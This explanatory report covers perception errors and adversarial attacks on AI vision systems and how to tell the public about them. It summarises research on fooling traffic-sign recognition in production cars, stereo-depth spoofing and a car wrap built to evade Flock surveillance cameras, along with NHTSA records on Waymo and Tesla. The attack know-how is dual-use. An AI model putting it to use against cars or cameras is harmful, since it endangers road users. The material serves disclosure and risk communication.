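# Telling the public about rare errors and adversarial attacks in AI vision systems

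## What is a perception error, and what is an adversarial attack?

A vision system is a camera with software, usually a trained neural network, that detects and names what is in view. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on many labelled examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. Carmakers use vision systems to find lane markings, pedestrians, other vehicles and road signs, and similar software names objects for robots, phones and security cameras. Road-sign recognition, which detects traffic signs and shows them to the driver or acts on them, is now ordinary equipment in cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 use windscreen cameras for this purpose.

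AI vision systems make mistakes. Some have ordinary causes, such as snow on a sign, and researchers have shown that people can also cause some on purpose. A company that sells such a system has to tell the public about both kinds without scaring people away from equipment that helps them or encouraging them to rely on it too much. This is difficult partly because the word "error" covers both a wrong label on a single video frame, which nobody will ever notice, and a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway.

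### One road sign, from camera to dashboard

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides a car's perception into four stages: sensing, data processing, perception and output. As a car approaches a 50 km/h sign, its camera records a series of images, which a dirty lens, low sun or poor calibration can spoil. Software then cleans and aligns them, in some cars together with measurements from radar or laser scanners. A network finds and identifies the sign, and the result goes to whatever part of the car uses it.

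Finding a sign and naming it are separate tasks that can fail separately. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) proposes a design in which one network locates the sign in the image and a second takes a sharper crop of that spot and picks one of 35 sign types. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a sign-recognition program on the kind of hardware used in cars and found that its trouble on dark rural roads was in finding signs. The program reliably gave the correct name to signs it found in the dark, and it named a left-curve sign with 92% confidence despite the glare of oncoming headlights.

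A vision system can identify a road sign correctly and still misunderstand what it requires. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines sign recognition as locating, recognising and interpreting signs as constraints on driving. Interpretation matters because a 50 sign may apply only to lorries or only to the exit lane. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets technical rules for the speed-limit assistants that EU law requires in motor vehicles, and it distinguishes between two speed limits. The "applicable" speed limit is the legal maximum for that vehicle on that road, and the "perceived" speed limit is what the system works out from signs, maps or both. An error is a difference between the two. The rules do not require a system to allow for special conditions that change the national limit, such as the weather, the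 time of day or a trailer, so a car can display the wrong limit even if it has recognised every sign correctly.

The driver notices only the last step. Under the regulation, the perceived limit appears in the driver's direct field of view, and the car either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to hold the speed down. The timing of the display depends on the type of sign. When Wang and colleagues tried four recent car models, the three that could recognise speed limits showed a new one only when the car was halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit starts there. One model kept a detected stop sign on display until the car had passed it.

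### Three kinds of perception error

A perception error occurs when a vision system misses something present, reports something absent, or gives an object the wrong name. This definition depends only on the system's output, whatever the internal cause. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) also defines "hallucinations" by their observable effects. In its example, an insect landed on the lens of a rear camera, and the software added a giant fly to its picture of the car's surroundings.

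*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the other errors, from research software run on recorded drives. In one miss, a program that combines cameras with a laser scanner failed for about 16 seconds to report a real vehicle in the car's own lane. Another program reported a phantom object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds, and a car that braked for it would have slowed by about 26 km/h. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives an example of a wrong name, a 20 limit sign that a network often classed as a 70. It also reports school-crossing signs classed as cycle crossings, which is much less dangerous because both signs tell the driver to look out.

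The number of errors is a poor guide to the danger. Kaul and colleagues point out that the usual scores for detection software penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as missing a vehicle 10 metres directly ahead. They scored each error by the braking or steering it would require, and between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. They chose the thresholds themselves, and they do not offer the scores as a substitute for testing a whole car.

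They also treat a phantom object mainly as a cause of needless braking, and a missed object as the source of late, hard braking. That may understate the danger of phantoms. Nascimento and colleagues simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with a perception error added, and found that both phantom and missed objects significantly raised the odds of a collision. Stopping needlessly is dangerous at a junction with cross traffic, which probably explains the difference.

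### Errors in the network and errors in the car

Engineers often report a model-level result, which is how frequently a network makes errors on single images. A system-level result is how often the finished product shows or does the wrong thing. The two can differ widely because a car takes many images of each sign and remembers what it has detected. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a known object only after failing to detect it nine times in a row. Cars on sale can remember objects for much longer. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there.

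If a car registers a sign after its network detects it in any one of five images, it will miss fewer real signs but display more phantom ones than if it relied on a single image. Suppose the network misses a sign in 10% of images, and each miss is independent of the others. The car then misses the sign only if all five images fail, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the network reports a phantom sign at the same 10% rate, also independently, the car displays the phantom if any of the five images contains it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

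Real errors are rarely independent from one image to the next, though. A faded sign is faded in every image, and the vehicle that went unreported for 16 seconds was missed in many consecutive images. The system-level miss rate must therefore be well above 1 in 100,000, and only tests of the finished car can measure it. A buyer can learn very little about how the car will behave from a notice that quotes a network's score on single images.

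### Ordinary causes and deliberate attacks

Many perception errors happen without an attacker. The European Commission lists missing, damaged or misplaced signs, bad weather and complicated restrictions among the causes that can leave a speed assistant with ambiguous information. Unfamiliar objects can also cause errors. The program in *Beyond Benchmarks* had learned 41 types of sign, so it could not correctly identify a sign of any other type.

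An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what a camera sees, made so that the system errs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. It does not cover inaccuracy that arises without an adversary. The difference is intent, which is not always clear from a damaged sign. The Commission's list includes vandalised and manipulated signs alongside bad weather. A sticker that a bored teenager puts on a stop sign is ordinary damage even if a car then misses the sign, but the same sticker is an attack if someone put it there to deceive cars. Rain and darkness are never attacks, although Gupta and Passerone note that such conditions can amplify or mask the effects of one.

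A hiding attack prevents the system from detecting a real road sign, so a driver who relies on the display may run a stop sign. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there, so the car may brake without reason. In other attacks, the system detects the sign but misidentifies it.

A network can fail over a change that a person would ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks learn any pattern that predicts the right label, including brittle ones that mean nothing to people, so a change can disturb those patterns while the sign looks the same to a driver. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that networks represent more features than their internal space can keep separate, and that this overlap is at least one cause. *Why Does Robustness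 Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes the cause as still an open question.

The distinction between accident and attack matters less to a driver than to a company that wants to say how likely an error is. The driver's remedy for both is to look at the road and obey the sign that is there. Fog and faded paint recur, so the company can drive test cars through them and count the errors. An attack happens when somebody decides to carry it out, so test drives can't measure how likely one is.

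The public mostly learns about attacks through coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a weakness to the maker and publish after an agreed period. Wang and colleagues had mixed success attacking production cars. They reported the successful attacks to the manufacturer and agreed with the companies not to reveal exactly which models they had tested. Readers therefore know that some popular car had the weakness, but owners cannot tell whether theirs did.

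### Drivers and passengers

The usual scale for automated cars comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). PAVE's *SAE Levels* (2026), a handout for the public, repeats the society's wording for the lower levels: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". The person must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals. At the top of the scale, the features "will not require you to take over driving", according to SAE International's chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), which gives a local driverless taxi as an example.

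With driver assistance, a person must supervise the system and can correct its errors. In a driverless system, the people aboard are passengers. Level 3 falls between the two, since the car drives itself in some conditions, such as a traffic jam, but may prompt the person to take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes from driving automation any system that only informs or warns, such as a display of road signs, because it does not change the driver's role.

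Supervising drivers and passengers in driverless taxis need different messages because they can do different things. "In heavy snow the car may miss signs, so read them yourself" tells a supervising driver when to take care and how. A passenger can't act on that warning during the ride, and advice to stay alert would only add worry. The passenger's one real decision is whether to take the taxi, which depends on how it compares with the other ways of getting there. Giving drivers the passengers' message is a worse mistake, because a driver who hears only that the system has an excellent overall record may feel free to stop watching the road.

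### What "alarming" and "misleading" mean

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a standard review, distinguishes misuse, relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, rejecting what it can do. The attitudes behind these are overtrust, relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and undertrust, relying on it less. Calibrated trust is reliance in proportion to performance. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical, which is the case for nearly everyone who buys a car.

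A survey or driving study could check whether a message causes alarm or false comfort. A message causes alarm if readers judge the risk to be well above what the evidence supports, or if they give up a safer option because of the message. It causes false comfort if they judge the risk to be well below what the evidence supports, or if they stop supervising a system that needs supervision. The test should cover both beliefs and behaviour, because a driver can estimate the risk accurately and still look at a phone.

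The half about behaviour depends on whether the option people gave up was really safer, which is a fact outside the message. Someone who switches off a useful speed warning after reading about sticker attacks has lost some protection. Someone who turns down a driverless taxi and takes an equally safe bus is no less safe, so the notice has not alarmed them in this sense unless they also badly misjudged the risk.

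The half about beliefs needs a risk expressed in some unit. A frequency word, such as "rare" or "common", leaves each reader to supply a number. A frequency statement gives a count out of a stated total, or denominator, such as 3 in 10,000 trips. The denominator might be miles, trips, signs passed or drivers per year, and the choice changes what the figure means. The European Commission requires a speed assistant to determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. Because the denominator is distance, one long stretch with the wrong limit and dozens of short ones can produce the same 90%, so the figure doesn't show what share of signs the car got wrong.

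Whoever runs the test also has to decide beforehand how far an estimate must be from the evidence to count as "well above" or "well below" it. Suppose the threshold is a factor of ten, the evidence supports 3 failures in 10,000 trips, and 100 people read the notice. Sixty of them put the risk at about 3 in 10,000, twenty at 1 in 100, and twenty at 1 in a million. The median answer matches the evidence, even though the notice has alarmed twenty readers and falsely reassured twenty others.

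## What have public tests of attacks on sign and object recognition found?

Researchers knew how to fool sign-reading software for several years before anyone tested the attacks on a range of production cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, credits Eykholt and colleagues with the first investigation of how well sign classifiers resist them. A classifier is a network that names the sign in an image without having to find it first. In work published in 2017 and 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put printed stickers on a real stop sign. A research classifier misidentified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car.

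In a 2017 paper with "no need to worry" in its title, Lu and colleagues argued that attacks had little effect on detectors, networks that find a sign as well as name it, in moving cars. A car's camera records a sign at many sizes and angles as the car approaches, and an altered sign fooled the networks at only a few of them. But in tests by Eykholt and colleagues in 2018, a detector missed an altered stop sign in more than 85% of video frames in a laboratory and in a smaller share outdoors.

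Both groups counted images from research networks, and neither checked the dashboard of a production car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-classification system, with a consistent effect in real driving. This showed that such an attack is possible, but a result from one system cannot show how common the weakness is. According to Wang and colleagues, the few other attempts on commercial systems also covered only one vehicle model each, and in some cases the researchers did not identify it.

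### Thirty combinations on four popular cars

Wang and colleagues tested attacks from published papers on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They estimate that these models account for at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They tested 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and ran each combination three times. The attacks succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations, or 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

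Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and those attacks worked in every run. Attacks from university laboratories can therefore defeat a car on sale with complete reliability, though they mostly fail. The average of 6.67% describes none of the four cars, because some of the attacks reliably defeated one function of one car, while the other three cars resisted everything the researchers tried.

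The percentage also depends on what the researchers chose to test. Ten more attacks that failed on every car would have lowered it sharply without making the vulnerable car any safer.

Part of the drop from 51.6% occurs because a pattern developed against one network may not work on another, and carmakers do not publish their networks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared older attacks with a new one in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. In computer-generated scenes, one older attack fooled the network used to develop it 98.6% of the time, but it fooled seven other networks an average of about 5% of the time.

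The tests on the four cars leave many questions unanswered. Wang and colleagues ran them on sunny afternoons between one and four o'clock and used a light meter to keep conditions steady, so the runs are comparable but do not show what would happen at dusk or in rain. Three runs are too few to show that a failed attack would always fail. The cars are unnamed, and their makers may have changed the software since. Most importantly, a car's resistance to published attacks is weak evidence that it would resist new ones.

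### Why a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory, which they found in three of the four cars, is another major reason for the low success rate. The memory lasts until the sign no longer matters, typically when the car passes the sign's location. It greatly helps or hinders an attack, depending on the attacker's goal.

The researchers illustrate this with an attack that works on half of the video frames, which gives it a model-level score of 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a stop sign, the network still finds the sign in the other half of the frames. One detection is enough for the car to register the sign and keep it, so the driver sees a stop sign on the display and the attack's success rate is 0%. If the attack is meant to make a phantom sign appear, the network reports one in half of the frames, the car registers it and keeps it, and the success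 rate is 100%.

Suppose that a car registers anything its network reports in at least one of 20 images, and that the images are independent. A hiding attack must then work on all 20 images, while an appearing attack needs to work on only one. A hiding attack that works on 90% of images succeeds with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and an appearing attack that works on only 10% succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A reader who compared only the per-image rates would be far more worried about the hiding attack. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that, when a car remembers what it has detected, a hiding attack can never be easier than an appearing attack, and the gap between their success rates can exceed 93 percentage points.

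This partly settles the disagreement between Lu and Eykholt. If a car stores the signs it detects, Lu and colleagues were right about hiding attacks, and for a stronger reason than they gave. A detector that misses a stop sign in 85% of frames still finds it in the other 15%, which may be enough. But their reassurance does not extend to phantom signs, because a false detection lasting a fraction of a second, which they would have treated as harmless, can stay on the display until the car has driven past.

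Memory can't explain all of the failures on the four cars. It helps an appearing attack, which aims to create a phantom sign, so if one failed on a car with a memory, the likeliest explanation is that the car's network rarely detected the sign. The researchers call memory a potential factor. They inferred it from how the cars behaved and could not inspect the software to check.

### A 97% success rate for false signs

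In November 2025 Ma and colleagues published tests of a new appearing attack they had developed, which they tried on two cars from leading brands. They aimed to make one car report a 5 km/h speed limit and the other show a children-crossing sign, partly because one of the cars has no stop-sign function. They drove past ten times in each scenario while an observer in the back seat watched the dashboard and the central screen. Between passes they moved the car away until its memory had cleared. The false signs appeared on 97% of passes.

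The results need not conflict, because the two teams measured different things. Every attack in the 2025 test was an appearing attack, the kind that memory helps. The attack was also new and carried over better to unfamiliar networks, with an average success rate of 82.7% across eight research networks, against 15% to 46% for older attacks in the same comparison. Wang and colleagues calculated success rates over combinations of attack, car and sign, many of which never worked. Ma and colleagues calculated them over passes, using a single attack that worked on both of their cars. The two teams also used different cars and signs.

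The two teams do not disagree, and they share two members, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen. Ma and colleagues cite the earlier tests as a reason for caution about their own, which covered two systems and two types of sign and may not represent the rest of the market. Together, the tests suggest that published attacks transferred poorly in 2024 and that a better one existed a year later. The share of cars on the road that are vulnerable to the better attack is unknown.

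The 97% figure comes from a few dozen drives on a sunny afternoon. For other conditions, the only evidence comes from testing a network rather than a car, and it is mixed. In outdoor footage, the false stop sign fooled a research network in 85.4% of cases on sunny days and 47.8% at night, while the false speed limit fooled it in more than 96% of cases in both conditions. Ma and colleagues expect that a car's memory could make even the night-time stop-sign attack succeed every time, but this is an inference, since they did not test the two cars at night.

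The researchers also recorded only what the cars displayed, not whether they would have braked. They tested braking in a driving simulator, where the simulated car stopped for the phantom stop sign in all 10 runs but never stopped for the three older attacks. The older attacks registered only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. These results apply to the simulator's driving software, but a real car may check a stop sign against its map or leave the braking to the driver.

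The researchers showed images to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real sign of the relevant type. About 21% thought that the new attack images did, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Most people who looked directly at the false sign would therefore realise that no real one was there. But the participants were studying pictures to answer a question, which is very different from driving. A driver who notices an unexpected speed limit on the dashboard may assume that they missed the sign.

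Ma and colleagues tried three published defences that look for suspicious regions in an image, and the attack still succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time. The network found only 4% of genuine signs with the defence that blocked the most attacks, and 97% with the one that blocked the fewest. A carmaker's claim that its product blocks most attacks therefore means little unless the company also reports how many genuine signs the product now misses.

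### When the camera misjudges distance

Recognizing an object correctly is of limited use if the system puts it in the wrong place. Many robots and drones, and some vehicles, judge distance with a stereo camera, which is two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and software calculates the distance from the shift. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues reported in *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026) that an attacker can control the distance such a system estimates for a real obstacle.

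The tests covered two widely used calculation methods, three neural networks, a program that combines stereo images with laser scanner data, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. All had the weakness in some form. With the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. A car at 40 km/h covers 12 metres in just over a second, so errors of that size could make it brake too late or unnecessarily.

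The team also tested a real vehicle, and a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular package of self-driving software. The results at speeds up to 40 km/h come only from a simulator. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the physical tests took place at the university's controlled facility for autonomous vehicles. The equipment did not include any carmaker's own perception system, so the study is better evidence about stereo cameras as components than about a particular car. A carmaker could combine the camera with radar or ignore brief, sudden jumps in measured distance, but it would have to test whether that helped. The study's one combined system, a camera with a laser scanner, was also vulnerable.

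This error can happen without an attacker, because regularly repeating features, such as the stripes of a fence, can lead the software to match the wrong points in the two images. "These things can also happen naturally," said Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, in the University of Florida account, and she described the result as a safety problem for that reason. The study is unusually useful to someone writing a notice because a warning that the device may misjudge its distance from fences and similar surfaces gives owners of drones or robot mowers something they can act on. The same warning also covers errors caused deliberately, without mentioning attackers.

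Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that detects and suppresses the false matches. The public may never learn whether any product adopts it. heise online's *Study*, a news article about similar work on thermal cameras in vehicles, reports that Rampazzi's team had alerted some manufacturers but that she did not expect to hear back, because companies generally keep their algorithms private. Every test of a commercial product leaves the same uncertainty, because the maker can update the software at any time while the published result keeps circulating. An update could also introduce a weakness that the tested version did not have.

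### A Toyota that a camera did not classify as a car

The attacker in the best-known object-recognition test of 2026 was a man who wanted to avoid surveillance. Flock makes roadside cameras that read licence plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. At the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas in August, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the car-video company Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera. The car was wrapped in a pattern from Swearingen's project, noRecognition. Swearingen said afterwards that they had "proved it was effective", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

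The camera still recorded the Yaris, and anyone watching the footage would have seen a conspicuous small car, but by Swearingen's account the software did not classify it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released the video. A month later, Carscoops (2026) described a comparison in which the system did detect the Yaris without its wrap. The comparison matters because cameras sometimes miss ordinary cars, so a failure is weak evidence that the wrap works unless the same camera has detected the same car without it. The article also listed drawbacks, including that the wrap blocked the side windows.

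Much of the coverage repeated Swearingen's figure of about 31 million tests. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) puts the number at 31.7 million and reports that the tests were digital. They ran on a computer against detection programs, so their results are model-level. There was only one run past a real Flock camera at Def Con. More digital tests do not make up for that, since they can't reproduce the camera's lens, its video compression or whatever the company's software does after detection.

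Swearingen also said that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source programs he had tried, some of them related to software in commercial surveillance products. He did not claim that a single pattern defeated all 11. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had solved the problem of beating one model but was still looking for a pattern that worked across many at once. Older sign attacks ran into the same difficulty on production cars.

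When police officers or others search such a camera network and find no record of a vehicle, the vehicle may still have passed and may still be in the footage. Darkness, dirt and ordinary software errors could already cause such misses, and the Yaris shows that people can also cause them deliberately.

### Which findings a user needs to know

All of these studies report something called a success rate, and the table shows how little the rates have in common.

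| Result | What the figure counts | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 84.8%, sticker attack on a research classifier (2018) | Video frames from one moving car | A car would misread the sign on most drives |
| 6.67%, Wang and colleagues | Combinations of attack, car and sign | Every car has a small weakness |
| 100%, Wang and colleagues | Runs of the two successful combinations, on one car | Cars in general are defenceless |
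| 97%, Ma and colleagues | Passes by two cars, false signs only | The attack would work on 97% of cars |
| 11 out of 11, Swearingen | Programs that some pattern defeated on a computer | One pattern defeats every camera |

Each figure is accurate, but applies only when somebody is carrying out the attack. A success rate of 97% describes what may happen when a driver meets that false sign, but doesn't measure the chance of meeting one. Reassuring figures have the same limitation. A company that quoted 6.67% to show that its cars were safe would also be using an average that includes other companies' cars and attacks that were already old when the researchers tested them.

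Drivers need to know that the display can leave out a real sign or show one that does not exist, and that the signs on the road take precedence over it. The same notice should explain in plain terms the finding that a car may detect a sign in a single image and then keep it in memory. Otherwise, a driver who sees a limit stay on the screen for half a minute may take this as confirmation that the sign is real. For cars that act on signs, the notice should also include a warning that the car may slow down for a sign that is not there.

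Most drivers gain little from a laboratory's percentage, because they would take the same precautions whether it was 50% or 97%. The exception is the owner of the car whose stop-sign function failed every time, who has reason to ignore the stop-sign display until the maker fixes it. Averaging the results across four models would hide that failure.

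## How often do vision systems fail on the road, and have real attacks occurred?

The way to find out how often cars are attacked, or fail without an attack, is to look at records of cars in use. In the United States, many of those records come from the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA learns of failures from crash reports that companies must file, owners' complaints and data it demands from manufacturers. An investigation often starts as a preliminary evaluation and may become an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must open before it can seek a recall. A software recall usually means an update, so the car may not need to go to a garage.

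NHTSA counts incidents and crashes, not perception errors. Its files often don't show whether the fault lay with the software that detects objects, the software that plans the car's path, or a person.

### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, announced two recalls on 20 November 2026 because its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a count of 3,871. Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that California had already banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said three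 cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

Waymo had recalled cars for a similar fault in June. The Washington Times (2026) reported that its taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco area. The recall report said the cars might do this because they put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Only the failure to recognise the zone is a perception error, and the report doesn't show how many of the 13 events involved one.

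A recall in May is easier to classify because the cars perceive the hazard correctly but respond dangerously. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down but do not stop.

Waymo's school-bus case has run for more than a year. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus sometimes drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Campus Safety Magazine reported in *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) that the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes that school year.

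Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March. The public cannot see the total number of incidents, according to a blog post on the filing (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*). Still, a company that tells the public it has fixed a fault should also say how it checked.

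The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents, in which a remote assistant's error was partly to blame. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car's system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

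Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, and these facts do not show that the incident was a simple vision failure or that people do better.

### Teslas in glare, at red lights and braking for nothing

Tesla sells driver assistance under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), and the driver has to supervise both. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) covers partly redacted federal filings. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, September 2026) describes a New Jersey crash in which Tesla's own data showed driver assistance engaged. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, September 2026) describes two Teslas that were stationary in live lanes, for reasons that Tesla had redacted.

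"Engaged" means only that the system was on. The car in New Jersey may have missed the stop sign, or detected it and failed to brake, or the driver may have overridden the system. These crashes belong in records of driver-assistance crashes, but nobody can yet count them as perception errors.

NHTSA has much better evidence about poor visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million cars. Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare or airborne dust can blind them. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

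The car missed something and, separately, failed to detect that its visibility was poor. A driver who has read that the system will warn them when visibility is poor may wait for the warning, and so could be worse off than a driver who has read nothing.

According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that it has a technique that eliminates the glare problem, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. That month NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The analysis now covers 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is looking at six more crashes that may be related, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

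The case was still active in July, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to hand over more documents. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), the agency is also examining Tesla's 2024 change of the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and its removal of the sound.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, into FSD's compliance with traffic laws. 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua story, lists 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 people injured at that time, among 2.88 million cars. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the system misread traffic lights, and others that it did not stop fully for a red one.

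A smaller case concerns an unproven allegation that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition that the agency took up in October, with four reports for about 1,000 vehicles. If the allegation is true, the cars may have read every sign and still misjudged when the lower limit applied.

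Phantom braking is by far the most frequently reported problem. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers about 25,900 reported incidents among 695,000 Teslas from 2021 and 2022. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no obstacle ahead. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which suggests that the software mistook shadows for obstacles, though NHTSA does not say so. The agency found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this did not rule out a defect.

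### What the counts leave out

NHTSA normally gives the number of vehicles covered, but to judge the risk, a user would need to know how often the cars were in situations where they could fail.

| Problem | Count | Who counted | Total given | Total a user would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars passing school buses, 2025 | 20 passes | Austin school district | 3,067 recalled vehicles | Stopped school buses the cars met in Austin |
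| Tesla crashes in poor visibility | 9 crashes | NHTSA, from crash and media reports | 2.4 million cars | Miles on FSD in glare, fog or dust |
| Tesla traffic violations | 58 reports | NHTSA | 2.88 million cars | Junctions crossed on FSD |
| Tesla phantom braking | About 25,900 reports | Tesla and NHTSA | 695,000 cars | Miles with the system on |

Nine crashes among 2.4 million cars is fewer than four per million. But some owners rarely use FSD, and most driving takes place in clear conditions, so the rate could be far higher for someone who uses it every morning into a low sun. Nine may also be an undercount, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

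Failures per mile are also a poor measure of how these cars handle school buses. When NHTSA opened that investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's system had reached 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace the fleet would cover 30 million miles in 15 weeks, so 20 passes in that time would be one every 1.5 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus, and many were in other cities. The failure rate would be 1 in 50 if the cars in Austin met 1,000 stopped buses, or 1 in 5,000 if they met 100,000. Waymo could work out the true figure from its own logs.

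Complaint counts also depend on how much attention a problem gets. Complaints to NHTSA about phantom braking rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and the agency noticed that they clustered around a recall, the opening of its investigation and press coverage. Reports then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software updates in early 2022 probably explain part of the fall. Owners may also have grown used to the braking or stopped bothering to complain.

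### Why a crash rate is not an error rate

Companies prefer to answer questions about safety with crash rates, usually crashes per million miles compared with a figure for human drivers. Crash rates are useful, but they don't show how often a vision system errs, because errors that don't cause a crash aren't counted. The companies' crash counts leave out the tens of thousands of phantom-braking reports about Teslas and the incident in Austin when a Waymo car passed a bus.

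Cars also crash without any perception error. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The car may have detected the child as soon as the child came into view and still had too little room to stop.

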